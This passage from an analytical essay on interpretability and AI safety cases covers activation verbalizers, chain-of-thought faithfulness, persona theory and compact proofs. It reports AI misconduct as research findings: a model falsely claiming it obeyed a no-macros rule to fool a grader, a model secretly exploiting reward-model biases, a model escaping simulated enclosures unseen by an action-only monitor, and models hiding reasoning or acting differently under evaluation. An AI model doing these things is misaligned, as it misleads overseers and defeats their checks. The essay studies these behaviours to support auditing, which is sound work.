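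A smaller experiment did test the effect on behaviour. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a note in its instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the description of its activations at the end of the note, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. With this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. Since the edit never mentioned odd numbers, it presumably worked by changing what the model represented about the reward. But the setting is artificial, and the original behaviour was so fragile that the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

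### How often the readable text is wrong

The verbalizer is a language model, so it can write a readable, plausible description by guessing at things that the activations don't contain. In one case, it reported that the text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors are common and that further training does not make them rarer. Claims about the general theme of a text are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more reliable. Deleting a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to verify individual claims. These findings all concern claims that readers can check against the text, and it is unknown whether the same rules of thumb hold for claims about the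 model's reasoning.

The three conditions help separate good descriptions from invented ones. The "white jacket" fails because it corresponds to nothing. The description of the reward passes because editing it changed the model's choice. Most of what a verbalizer writes has passed neither kind of check, so auditors should treat it as a source of hypotheses, as the researchers themselves recommend.

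They also measured how well the method finds a hidden motive, using the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly exploits biases in reward models and puts chocolate into recipes. AI agents audited the model, and an agent won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting those biases. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other tools for examining the model's internals.

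This is a large improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. If 15% were the chance of finding a real hidden motive, an audit that found nothing would lower an auditor's suspicion only from 10% to 8.6%. The results also depended heavily on the choice of layer. When a verbalizer read activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network, its output mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

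The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had the same hidden knowledge in its weights. When it mentioned reward models, it may have drawn partly on that knowledge instead of on the activations it was given. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, but it weakens the evidence that the motive was active in a particular reply.

The method also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to run on whole transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Some states may not translate into words at all. For example, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger, even if a simpler tool can detect it.

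### Chain of thought as self-description

A model's chain of thought is a kind of thought log that takes less work to obtain, because it is already in words and often mentions goals. It is most likely to match the model's computation when the model needs it to reach the answer. A network can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token, so on a long enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Researchers can test whether the model relies on the text by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

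When a model doesn't need its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can be a poor match for how it got there. Chalmers cites *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on new questions, and they wrote justifications that didn't mention the pattern. The written reasoning can also be right when the answer is wrong. Opus 4.6 sometimes repeatedly gave 48 as the answer to a problem, although its written calculations kept coming to 24.

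Other omissions are more worrying. In one programming task, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it had not. It never explained why in what it wrote, but the descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained from its activations referred to a grader whom the line might mislead.

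Newer models can do more without writing anything down. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests of how easily people can monitor the leading models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for models tested earlier.

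Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave a topic out without being told to.

Noticing that a repair job looks artificial and deciding to leave the checks alone this time surely takes less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, even though time spent on mathematics doesn't convert precisely into time spent scheming. A chain of thought that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the assistant didn't suspect one. A suspicious passage in the chain of thought is still useful because it gives an auditor something to investigate.

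Watching only what a model does is not a full substitute. In the weakest of AISI's simulated enclosures, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped in 45% of its attempts without alerting a monitor that saw its actions but not its reasoning. According to 凤凰网, the model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them.

### Character and narrow training

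A description of character, such as "honest" or "malicious", covers many beliefs and goals at once. It became a serious candidate for explaining language models after a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model unexpectedly began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

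In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain this through the way developers make chatbots. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of people, so it has to learn what those people are like. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a model at this stage as having no default personality. Later training makes the model play one character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, nearly all the time. On their account, each training example is also evidence about who the Assistant is.

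A made-up calculation shows how a narrow lesson could have broad effects. Suppose the model has to settle on one of two characters, and at first it gives odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious and not careful. A malicious programmer plants a security hole in half of all programs, and a careful one leaves a hole in 1% by accident. Each insecure program then changes the odds like this:

odds after = odds before × 0.5 / 0.01

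One example raises the probability of malice from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. A malicious character would also say malicious things about other subjects. Real training adjusts weights and does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but its effect is in the same direction.

The account also predicts when the effect should disappear. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, a careful programmer would be as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds hardly change. Researchers have found that training on the same insecure code does not make the model broadly malicious when the prompt includes such a request. In another result, unrelated to malice, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

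There is also evidence from inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the same broad effect under several kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Several of the features that became more active after this training represented misaligned characters, and a follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes them as causally linked to the misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues add that features for traits such as secrecy and sarcasm respond to human characters in ordinary text, and produce the same traits in the Assistant when researchers strengthen them.

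Descriptions of character therefore have some support on all three conditions, which is more than most mental descriptions of AI have. Their support is weakest on prediction. Marks and colleagues mostly apply their account to already published results, and the account allows more than one character to fit the same behaviour. Someone who gives bad medical advice might be malicious, incompetent or joking, and each would behave differently elsewhere. The account makes a firm prediction only if one can tell in advance which character the training will favour.

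Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. The network might only simulate the Assistant, or it might have its own aims and play the Assistant to serve them. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the theory captures only part of how current and future AI systems act. *A Case for Model Persona Research* addresses a need that developers have. They can train a model in only a limited set of situations, so they want a description that predicts its behaviour in the rest.

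Knowing the repair assistant's character may not tell us much about its behavior, because a character can include exceptions. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of label to its code only during evaluations. The model then added these labels when it could infer that it was being evaluated. Similarly, an assistant could be honest in general but careless about checks when it thinks nobody will look. Evidence of good character makes such carelessness less likely but does not rule it out.

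### Cognitive patterns

Jan Betley, who led the work on insecure code, now doubts that the usual vocabulary is good enough. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that good science often needs the right concepts first, and that for language models these may be concepts that match how training shapes the models. Betley proposes the cognitive pattern as the unit, meaning a computation inside the AI that certain contexts activate and that influences its actions. An example from earlier work is a cleaning robot that grabs whatever its vision system classifies as rubbish near the centre of its view.

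Training selects among patterns, making some more influential and others less. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions would differ without it. The repair assistant might have one pattern that traces an error to its source and another that edits a check after several failed repairs. If editing the check earned a good score during training, the second pattern would become more influential, whether or not we would say the assistant wanted to cheat.

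This vocabulary has advantages for safety claims. It doesn't require the assistant's tendencies to add up to a consistent set of goals, and it directs attention to the contexts that activate each tendency. The condition that changing the internal state must change behaviour is almost part of the definition of a pattern. But until someone finds the pattern in the network, saying that the assistant "has a check-editing pattern" only redescribes the tampering it is meant to explain.

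Patterns may also predict less than goals do. If the assistant finds a new way to pass after engineers lock the check files, a pattern of editing those files can't explain it. Explaining it would take a broader pattern of passing checks by any means, which is effectively a goal. Betley judges a vocabulary by whether it helps people understand, predict and align models, so the choice between patterns and goals should depend on which predicts such cases better.

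### Where human terms mislead

Words such as "believe" and "want" carry expectations about people that may not hold for a model. Researchers have edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, much as someone with that belief would. But when they gave it a sentence about a tower in Rome with the name left blank, it did not fill in the Eiffel Tower, although a person with that belief readily would.

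The essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* discusses a similar failure, the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to conclude that B is A. The essay takes this as a sign that models store knowledge quite differently from humans. It also insists that one has to argue for what such errors mean, not just list them.

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) suggest that if language models think at all, they think by association rather than by rational inference. That would undermine the intentional stance in particular, since the stance predicts what a system will do by working out what would be rational. An associative system would match those predictions only where its training had linked the right ideas. Opus 4.6's answers in Russian look more like the result of a strong association than of a considered belief about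 the user.

Chalmers accepts that the psychology of AI may be very unlike ours, but thinks a system that wants something must still tend to do what it believes will bring it about. Otherwise, there would be no point in calling its states beliefs and desires. This seems right, but it doesn't imply that a model will notice what follows from its beliefs, keep the same goals from one conversation to the next, or recognise a rule when it is worded differently.

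The Eiffel Tower edit shows how the three conditions address this. It changed an internal state, and the travel advice changed as predicted, so the description was more than a figure of speech. The prediction about the unnamed tower failed, so "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" was too broad. The edit produced a narrower state that works in one direction.

The same kind of problem is likely to arise when a developer writes that the repair assistant "knows the rule against tampering". A person who knew the rule would apply it in a long conversation, in another language, and to a check with a different name. The assistant may not, so evaluators have to test each case separately, or find the internal state that represents the rule and show that it controls the assistant's choices in all three.

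## Fidelity against comprehensibility

Explanations usually lose accuracy as people shorten them. For example, "the assistant knows the rule against tampering" is easy to understand but may be false in long conversations. A record of every number the network computes in those conversations would avoid this mistake, but nobody could use it to decide whether to release the assistant. Researchers have begun to measure how much accuracy is lost when explanations are shortened.

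### Measuring the trade-off

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation matches what a system computes, including under interventions. To measure it, an evaluator chooses a set of inputs and interventions, uses the explanation to predict each result, and records the errors. Interchange-intervention accuracy is one such measure. The evaluator can report the average error or the largest error, and explanations may rank differently on the two.

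Comprehensibility is how well a given reader can use an explanation to predict, check or decide. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining understanding by a person's abilities, which is useful because abilities can be tested. An evaluator can give an explanation to some readers chosen at random, give the others no explanation, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. The result depends on the readers and the task as well as the explanation.

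Such tests are slow, so researchers often use length as a substitute. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, distinguishes three measures of length: the number of things an explanation refers to, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. None of them reliably predicts what a person will understand. Their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), points out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

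### A proof that explains nothing

The most accurate explanation of an output is a full trace of the computation that produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it is a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. For the imaginary trillion-parameter system in Buhl and colleagues' safety case, the trace for one token could contain about two trillion operations, if each weight took part in one multiplication and one addition. Reading it at one operation per second would take more than 60,000 years.

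*Evaluating Explanations* scores the trace against explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The trace does well on accuracy, precision (ruling out other outcomes) and testability. It does badly on simplicity, and on unification because it treats every input separately. It also lacks fruitfulness, meaning success on data that nobody had when the explanation was produced. This is its most serious failure for a safety claim, because the claim is mostly about repair jobs that customers haven't sent yet, and the trace of one job doesn't help predict the next.

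Another virtue, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation has it if no small change would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

Here accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. If we use base-2 logarithms and measure complexity in bits, an exception that takes 10 bits to write down has to make the data about 1,000 (2^10) times more probable to be worth adding. This penalises a developer who adds an exception after every failure.

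But favoring shorter explanations can discard a true exception. The 300 clean jobs fit both "the assistant always applies the rule" and "the assistant applies the rule only in tests", but the first scores higher because it is shorter. A safety claim therefore still requires testing the exceptions that would make it false.

Listing the result for every input has the same drawback as a trace. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Zhong and colleagues described part of their addition networks this way. The description was exact, but it was no shorter than what it described, and nobody could produce such a list for a network with many more inputs.

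### What compact proofs have measured

A curve can show the trade-off by plotting the smallest error achieved so far at each length of explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made the clearest measurements in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then wrote 102 procedures that use a network's weights to calculate a lower bound on its accuracy. Each calculation is a proof of that bound, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

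The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs (64^4). The shorter ones rely on knowing how the networks work. Each network has one attention head, which gives every number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number and then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is (50, 12, 7, 30). A mixture of 12 and 7 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would alone, so the researchers can show that the network gets this input right by checking simpler inputs that have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number, such as (50, 12, 12, 30) and (50, 7, 7, 30). The proof then checks combinations of three numbers instead of four. Even shorter proofs group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst about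 them.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved | Error rate it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% | 4.69% |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| No argument | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Checking combinations of three numbers makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Grouping small numbers makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 more points. The networks are the same throughout, so the guarantees drop because the proofs are weaker, not because the networks make more mistakes. The weaker guarantees can still decide whether a safety claim succeeds. If the limit were one error in 100, as it is for the repair assistant, the average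 network would meet it easily, but only the longest proof could show this.

Better understanding can improve a proof without lengthening it. Suppose one part of a network gives the correct answer 10 points when the largest number is even and none when it is odd, and another part does the reverse, so the correct answer always gets 10 points. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only zero, because it leaves out the fact that the number can't be both odd and even. Gross and colleagues used a technique that tracks some connections of this kind, which raised the accuracy they could prove from 34.9% to 70.2% with a proof of about the same length.

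### Why small errors add up

A proof has to allow for the worst combination of everything it leaves unexplained. If 100 parts of a network each have an unexplained error of 0.01, positive or negative, the total error could be as large as 1. If the signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.1. But the proof has to use the larger figure unless it shows that the errors partly cancel, and showing this may require explaining them.

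Errors can also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a limit of this form:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.01, the limit on the total error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 10.23 after ten.

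Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one-layer networks. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, and one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the product. Replacing the product with that pattern caused only a small error. When they instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was worthless.

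### Later proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. On average, running a network on every input took 2.20 seconds and proved 100% accuracy, while a proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 50.4% accuracy. A proof based on an earlier published explanation could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%.

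The 50.4% is an average of two very different groups. The proof guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and nothing for the rest. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit the explanation. The average for the other 55 was 91.7%. The failed proofs therefore helped show where the explanation was false. Interventions were less informative, because they gave similar results on a network for which the older explanation could not be right.

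However, a weak guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for the older explanation may give a weaker guarantee than necessary.

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes how to build them automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but finds features shared across many layers. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful limits within a single block of neurons but not for the whole model. Part of the error came from several features acting on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied an average of 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations.

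Fidelity and simplicity sometimes improve together. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calculates guaranteed limits on how far feature-based stand-ins for parts of GPT-2 can differ from the originals over a range of internal states. Retraining one stand-in specifically to reduce this difference lowered its guaranteed limit by about 90%, and the retrained version also used 81% fewer features at a time. The earlier version used more features and was less accurate than necessary, so it was not on the trade-off curve.

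Their other results are less encouraging. The differences were larger in later layers, and direct searches for bad cases found the same pattern, so loose proofs can't fully explain it. Small changes in wording could also change which features were most active, partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to such changes. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly note that a mechanism observed on one input is not guaranteed to hold for similar inputs, and they propose a way to certify some statements about attention over a limited range. So a developer who reports high fidelity on ordinary text has not shown that it holds throughout a safety claim's scope.

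### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard because it has to rule out even accidental interactions between parts. ARC proposes assuming that the unexplained parts contain no hidden pattern, and revising the estimate if someone finds one. People reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros because the digits look random. On the network that finds the largest of four numbers, this approach estimated the network's accuracy much more closely than the proofs did.

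ARC also proposes measuring length and error in the same unit:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains

Its example is an eight-input circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. A final OR gate joins the circuit's two halves and outputs TRUE if either half does.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
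| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half always gives the opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With random inputs, an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noting the gate takes one bit and removes much of the surprise. Adding the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and removes only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise. The complete explanation takes another seven bits and removes all the remaining surprise, because one of two opposite halves is always TRUE. On this measure, extra detail is worth including only if it removes more bits of surprise than it adds to the explanation.

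The default assumption is a weakness when someone may have hidden something, such as a backdoor, because an estimate would ignore it until someone pointed it out. Partly for this reason, ARC expects to have to search for explanations while the model is training. ARC's more specific goal for 2025, given in *Competing with sampling*, was to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling does. This is a sensible minimum standard, since an explanation adds little if it estimates the rate of tampering no better than 300 test jobs do.

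### When simplification misleads

Some critics think simplified explanations have no place in important decisions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports that Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for abandoning black-box models in high-stakes cases because explanations of them "must be wrong". Her reasoning is probably that a simple explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, while one that sometimes disagrees will sometimes mislead people who rely on it.

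*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends methods such as LIME, which fits a simple equation to a model's behaviour around one case to show which inputs mattered most. Critics object that the equation follows a different procedure from the model and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher replies that scientists learn much from idealised models that deliberately misrepresent their subjects, so an explanation can provide understanding without following the same procedure as the model or having perfect fidelity to it. Sullivan likewise notes that scientists have not usually demanded strict fidelity to the truth.

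Fleisher seems right that an inaccurate explanation can be a good one. An astronomer can calculate a planet's orbit quite well by treating the planet as a single point, but the same idealisation would imply that the Earth has no tides. Scientists usually know where their idealisations stop working, whereas people who explain neural networks often don't.

Rudin's alternative is to use a model simple enough to understand directly, which according to Fleisher is often about as accurate. This is a strong argument where such a model exists, but it helps less with the repair assistant, because nobody has a short list of rules that repairs software as well as a language model does.

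An error in an explanation matters for a safety claim only if it changes the answer somewhere within the claim's scope. Wu and colleagues' method makes this exact by calculating, for each input, how far the correct answer leads every other answer in the simplified model, and the most by which the real network could differ from that model. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the network must give the same answer, even if the explanation is inaccurate in other ways.

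Suppose a simplified account of the assistant scores honest repair two points above tampering on every job. One version of the account is off by half a point on every job, too little to change the choice. Another is exact on 99 jobs in 100 but off by five points on the remaining one. Its average error is 0.05 points, a tenth of the first version's, but it could miss tampering on that one job. A developer who chose the version with the lower average error would therefore pick the more dangerous one.

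The direction of an error also matters. An explanation that predicts tampering where there is none may delay a release, but one that misses real tampering makes the safety claim false. Compact proofs err only on the side of caution, so even the one that guaranteed 70.2% accuracy never overstated how accurate a network was.

### What people do with explanations

People can misuse an explanation that contains no errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of pre-registered randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw models that behaved identically and differed only in how many input features they had and whether their inner workings were visible.

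People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its advice when doing so would have helped them. Transparency also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much information.

The transparent version presumably showed people the model itself, so low fidelity can't explain this result. The same explanation improved one ability and damaged another, so comprehensibility is not a single quantity. Assessors of a safety case mostly need the second ability, because their job is to notice when something is wrong. The models in these experiments were probably much easier to follow than a language model, and assessors have more training and time than most experimental participants. Those differences might weaken or strengthen the effect, so a developer shouldn't assume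 that an explanation assessors call clear will also help them find faults.

The developer could test this by planting known faults in copies of the repair assistant and giving the explanation to only half of the assessors. If 50% of assessors found a given fault without the explanation and 70% found it with the explanation, the study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few developers have that many qualified assessors. Having fewer people each examine several copies would be more practical, provided that the copies contained different faults.

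### Summaries that people can check

Writing an explanation in layers can ease the trade-off. A board member might read that the assistant applies the rule against tampering to every job. The layers below that sentence would be the procedure the assistant follows, then the circuits that carry it out, and finally the network itself. Each layer would summarise the one below it, and an engineer could test whether the two agree.

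If each layer predicts whether the assistant will tamper on a given job, the errors are easy to add up. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the shares of jobs on which the sentence disagrees with the procedure, the procedure with the circuits, and the circuits with the network. Then

share of jobs on which the sentence is wrong about the network ≤ e₁ + e₂ + e₃

With shares of 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%, the sentence is wrong on at most 0.9% of jobs, just within the limit of one in 100. This bound holds however the errors are related, as long as all three shares are true of the same mix of jobs. Shares estimated from a sample need a margin for sampling error. None of the three accounts for an attacker who looks for jobs on which the layers disagree.

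The proofs by Wu and colleagues already have two layers. A person can study the simplified model, while a program called a verifier bounds how far the real network can differ from it. The person doesn't have to read the lower layer but must trust the verifier.

When no program can check the links between layers, assessors can check a sample of them. If 5% of the links in a long explanation are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if only one link in 1,000 is false, the same 60 checks have a 6% chance of finding it, and the false link might be the claim that the assistant ignores signs of testing. Assessors should therefore start with the links whose failure would make the safety claim false and check the rest at random.

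Layers also require an accurate summary that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the possibility that models use "alien concepts", which affect behaviour but no human could grasp. They state the opposite view as a conjecture, that people can understand everything important about such a system's behaviour, and leave the arguments for it to future work.

### AI systems as readers

If an explanation is too long for people, an AI system could read it for them. Researchers already do this on a small scale, for example when one model uses descriptions of another model's neurons to predict when those neurons will activate. ARC's explanations would be mathematical objects that algorithms both find and use, so no person would need to read them. ARC later described a plan in which an automated method would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and developers would train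 the model until that estimate was acceptably small.

How much people then have to trust depends on what the AI system produces. The safest output is an explanation that a simple program can check. The verifier that Wu and colleagues built gives a valid guarantee whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation only weakens the guarantee. A developer could accept explanations from an AI system that nobody trusts, as long as people trust the verifier and know that it checked the network being sold.

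They also have to trust that the verifier checked the right property. "Outputs the largest of four numbers" is easy to state exactly, but tampering is harder to define, because a customer's automatic check is sometimes wrong and the honest repair is to change it. An assistant proven never to edit a check would be unable to make some good repairs and could still tamper in other ways.

If the AI system instead reads the explanation and reports in words that it found no problem, people have to trust its ability and its honesty. They can test its ability with planted faults, but the results may not carry over to other kinds of faults. A second reader helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two readers each miss 10% of faults, both miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but as many as 10% if they tend to miss the same faults. This overlap is more likely when the readers were trained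 in similar ways or copied from the model they examine.

Honesty is harder to test, because an AI reader that could tell planted faults from real ones could report the planted ones correctly and still conceal a real one. ARC's plan has a related difficulty, because training a model to lower an estimate of its dangerous behaviour can either remove that behaviour or teach the model to behave in ways the estimate misses. ARC wants an estimator that withstands deliberate attempts to fool it for this reason. A developer who relies on an AI reader therefore needs a separate safety case for the reader, based on evidence that people can check without its help.

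## Which readers need which level

The same explanation will rarely suit both an engineer who has to fix a fault in the repair assistant and a customer whose files it damaged. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) starts from the idea that a system is opaque only to a particular person, who lacks the knowledge needed to explain its behaviour. People in different roles lack different knowledge, so an explanation that helps one of them may not help another.

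### One loan application, six roles

In 2018, Tomsett and colleagues listed six roles for people involved with a machine-learning system, using the example of a program that estimates the risk of lending money to an applicant. Zednik gives each of these roles a question based on Marr's levels: what the system does or why (computational), how it does it (algorithmic), or where (implementation).

The bank teller who types in the applicant's details is an operator and asks what the program does. The teller has to know, for instance, that a date of birth starts with the year, and which output to pass on. The executor, who decides on the loan, receives the number 0.794 and has to know that it means a fairly high risk. Zednik counts this as a why-question, because answering it means connecting the program's numbers to facts about the world. Examiners, such as regulators, also ask why. They may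 want to know whether the program has learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. The applicant, or decision-subject, wants to know which facts led to a refusal. Data-subjects, the earlier customers whose records trained the program, want to know what personal information it holds.

Only the creators, who build and maintain the program, regularly have to ask how it works. Zednik imagines that it has learned categories resembling character traits, and that it classes someone who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy. An engineer who wants to change such decisions has to find that category, and a list of weights would be little help. Where-questions concern hardware and are also mostly for creators. But someone investigating a fatal self-driving car crash may need to know which chip holds the data from the car's last moments.

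Most of these people therefore need to look at what the system responds to in the world, not at its internal workings. Zednik illustrates this with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. The friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Its correct labels for the photographs might satisfy an operator, but an officer deciding whether to fire would need to know what each label was based on.

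The level of a question can differ from the level of the evidence that answers it. Whether the repair assistant responds to signs of testing is a why-question, since those signs are part of its surroundings. Highlighting the influential parts of each picture would probably have revealed that the tank network was responding to clouds. But evaluators of the repair assistant may not know which signs to look for, so they may have to examine its activations. Examiners may therefore need internal evidence even for what Zednik's scheme classes as a why-question.

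### When a true explanation is not enough

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, objects that this scheme matches techniques to what people need to know but leaves out the values by which they judge an explanation, and that it omits people who fit none of the six roles, such as ethicists, policymakers and social scientists.

Kasirzadeh gives the example of Nora, a competent job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Suppose it rejected her because she is a woman. This explanation is true, and Nora can understand it, but it is not acceptable, because the algorithm should not have used her gender. Kasirzadeh therefore wants explanations to cover the designers' choices, including what they measured, which data they used and what they set the system to optimise. In one study of healthcare allocation systems, designers had used predicted costs to measure how much patients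 would benefit, which harmed Black patients. A list of the inputs that raised a patient's score would not have revealed this problem, because the mistake was in what the score measured.

The first objection is slightly unfair to Zednik, because the examiner in Zednik's scheme looks for discrimination and so already applies a value. The second objection is harder to answer. A customer who buys the repair assistant is at least an operator, but someone whose bank uses the repaired software has no role in the scheme, even though they could lose money.

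Nora's case also shows how an explanation differs from a justification. A justification gives reasons for thinking the decision was right, or at least permissible, and these depend on a standard that nobody can find by examining the mechanism. The employer could trace every number that led to Nora's rejection without justifying the rejection. Conversely, a lender who refuses a loan because the applicant's income is below a lawful, published minimum has justified the refusal if the software read the income correctly from a scanned payslip, even if nobody can explain how it did so.

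Some readers of a safety claim are also owed a justification. Suppose engineers could show that the repair assistant will tamper on one job in 200, within the developer's limit of one in 100. Customers could still ask who chose that limit, why they should bear the damage, and whether human review would really have cost too much. Engineers can't answer those questions by studying the network. But the developer still needs their work, because even good reasons would not justify the release if the reported failure rate were wrong.

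### Six readers of a safety claim

For advanced AI, the roles are somewhat different from those at the bank. The table applies the same approach to the repair assistant.

| Reader | Decision | Level needed | What the reader can check unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | What to change in the model | The algorithm, and the features, circuits or neurons that carry it out | Most findings, including whether a repair works |
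| Release committee | Whether to sell the assistant, and with what limits | Test results, and what the good behaviour depends on | Whether the claim covers the product on sale, and whether any staff disagree |
| Outside assessors | Whether to support or dispute the developer's claim | Any level at which the claim could fail | Whatever their access allows |
| Regulators | Whether to permit, restrict or penalise | Behaviour and design choices, and internals if the developer's argument relies on them | Whether the documents are complete and consistent |
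| Courts | Who is responsible for a particular harm | The cause of one event | What the company promised, and whether it kept records |
| The public | Whether to use the product or support new rules | Behaviour in ordinary words, with its limits | Their own experience, and the terms on which assessors worked |

Engineers are in the best position because they can test an explanation by acting on it. Zednik describes a study in which Bau and colleagues examined a network that generates pictures of churches and found the units that produced trees. When they switched these units off, the trees disappeared and the rest of each picture stayed largely intact. They removed unwanted textures in the same way.

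A release committee can't run such experiments, but it doesn't need technical training to ask whether the tested jobs were as long and varied as those customers will send. A court has the narrower task of finding what would have prevented one incident, which may be impossible unless the developer kept the logs and the exact version of the model.

### Assessors inside the companies

Readers who can't examine a model themselves depend on people who can, and until recently nearly all of those people worked for the developer. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report using public evidence and private evidence from existing internal documents, written answers and interviews.

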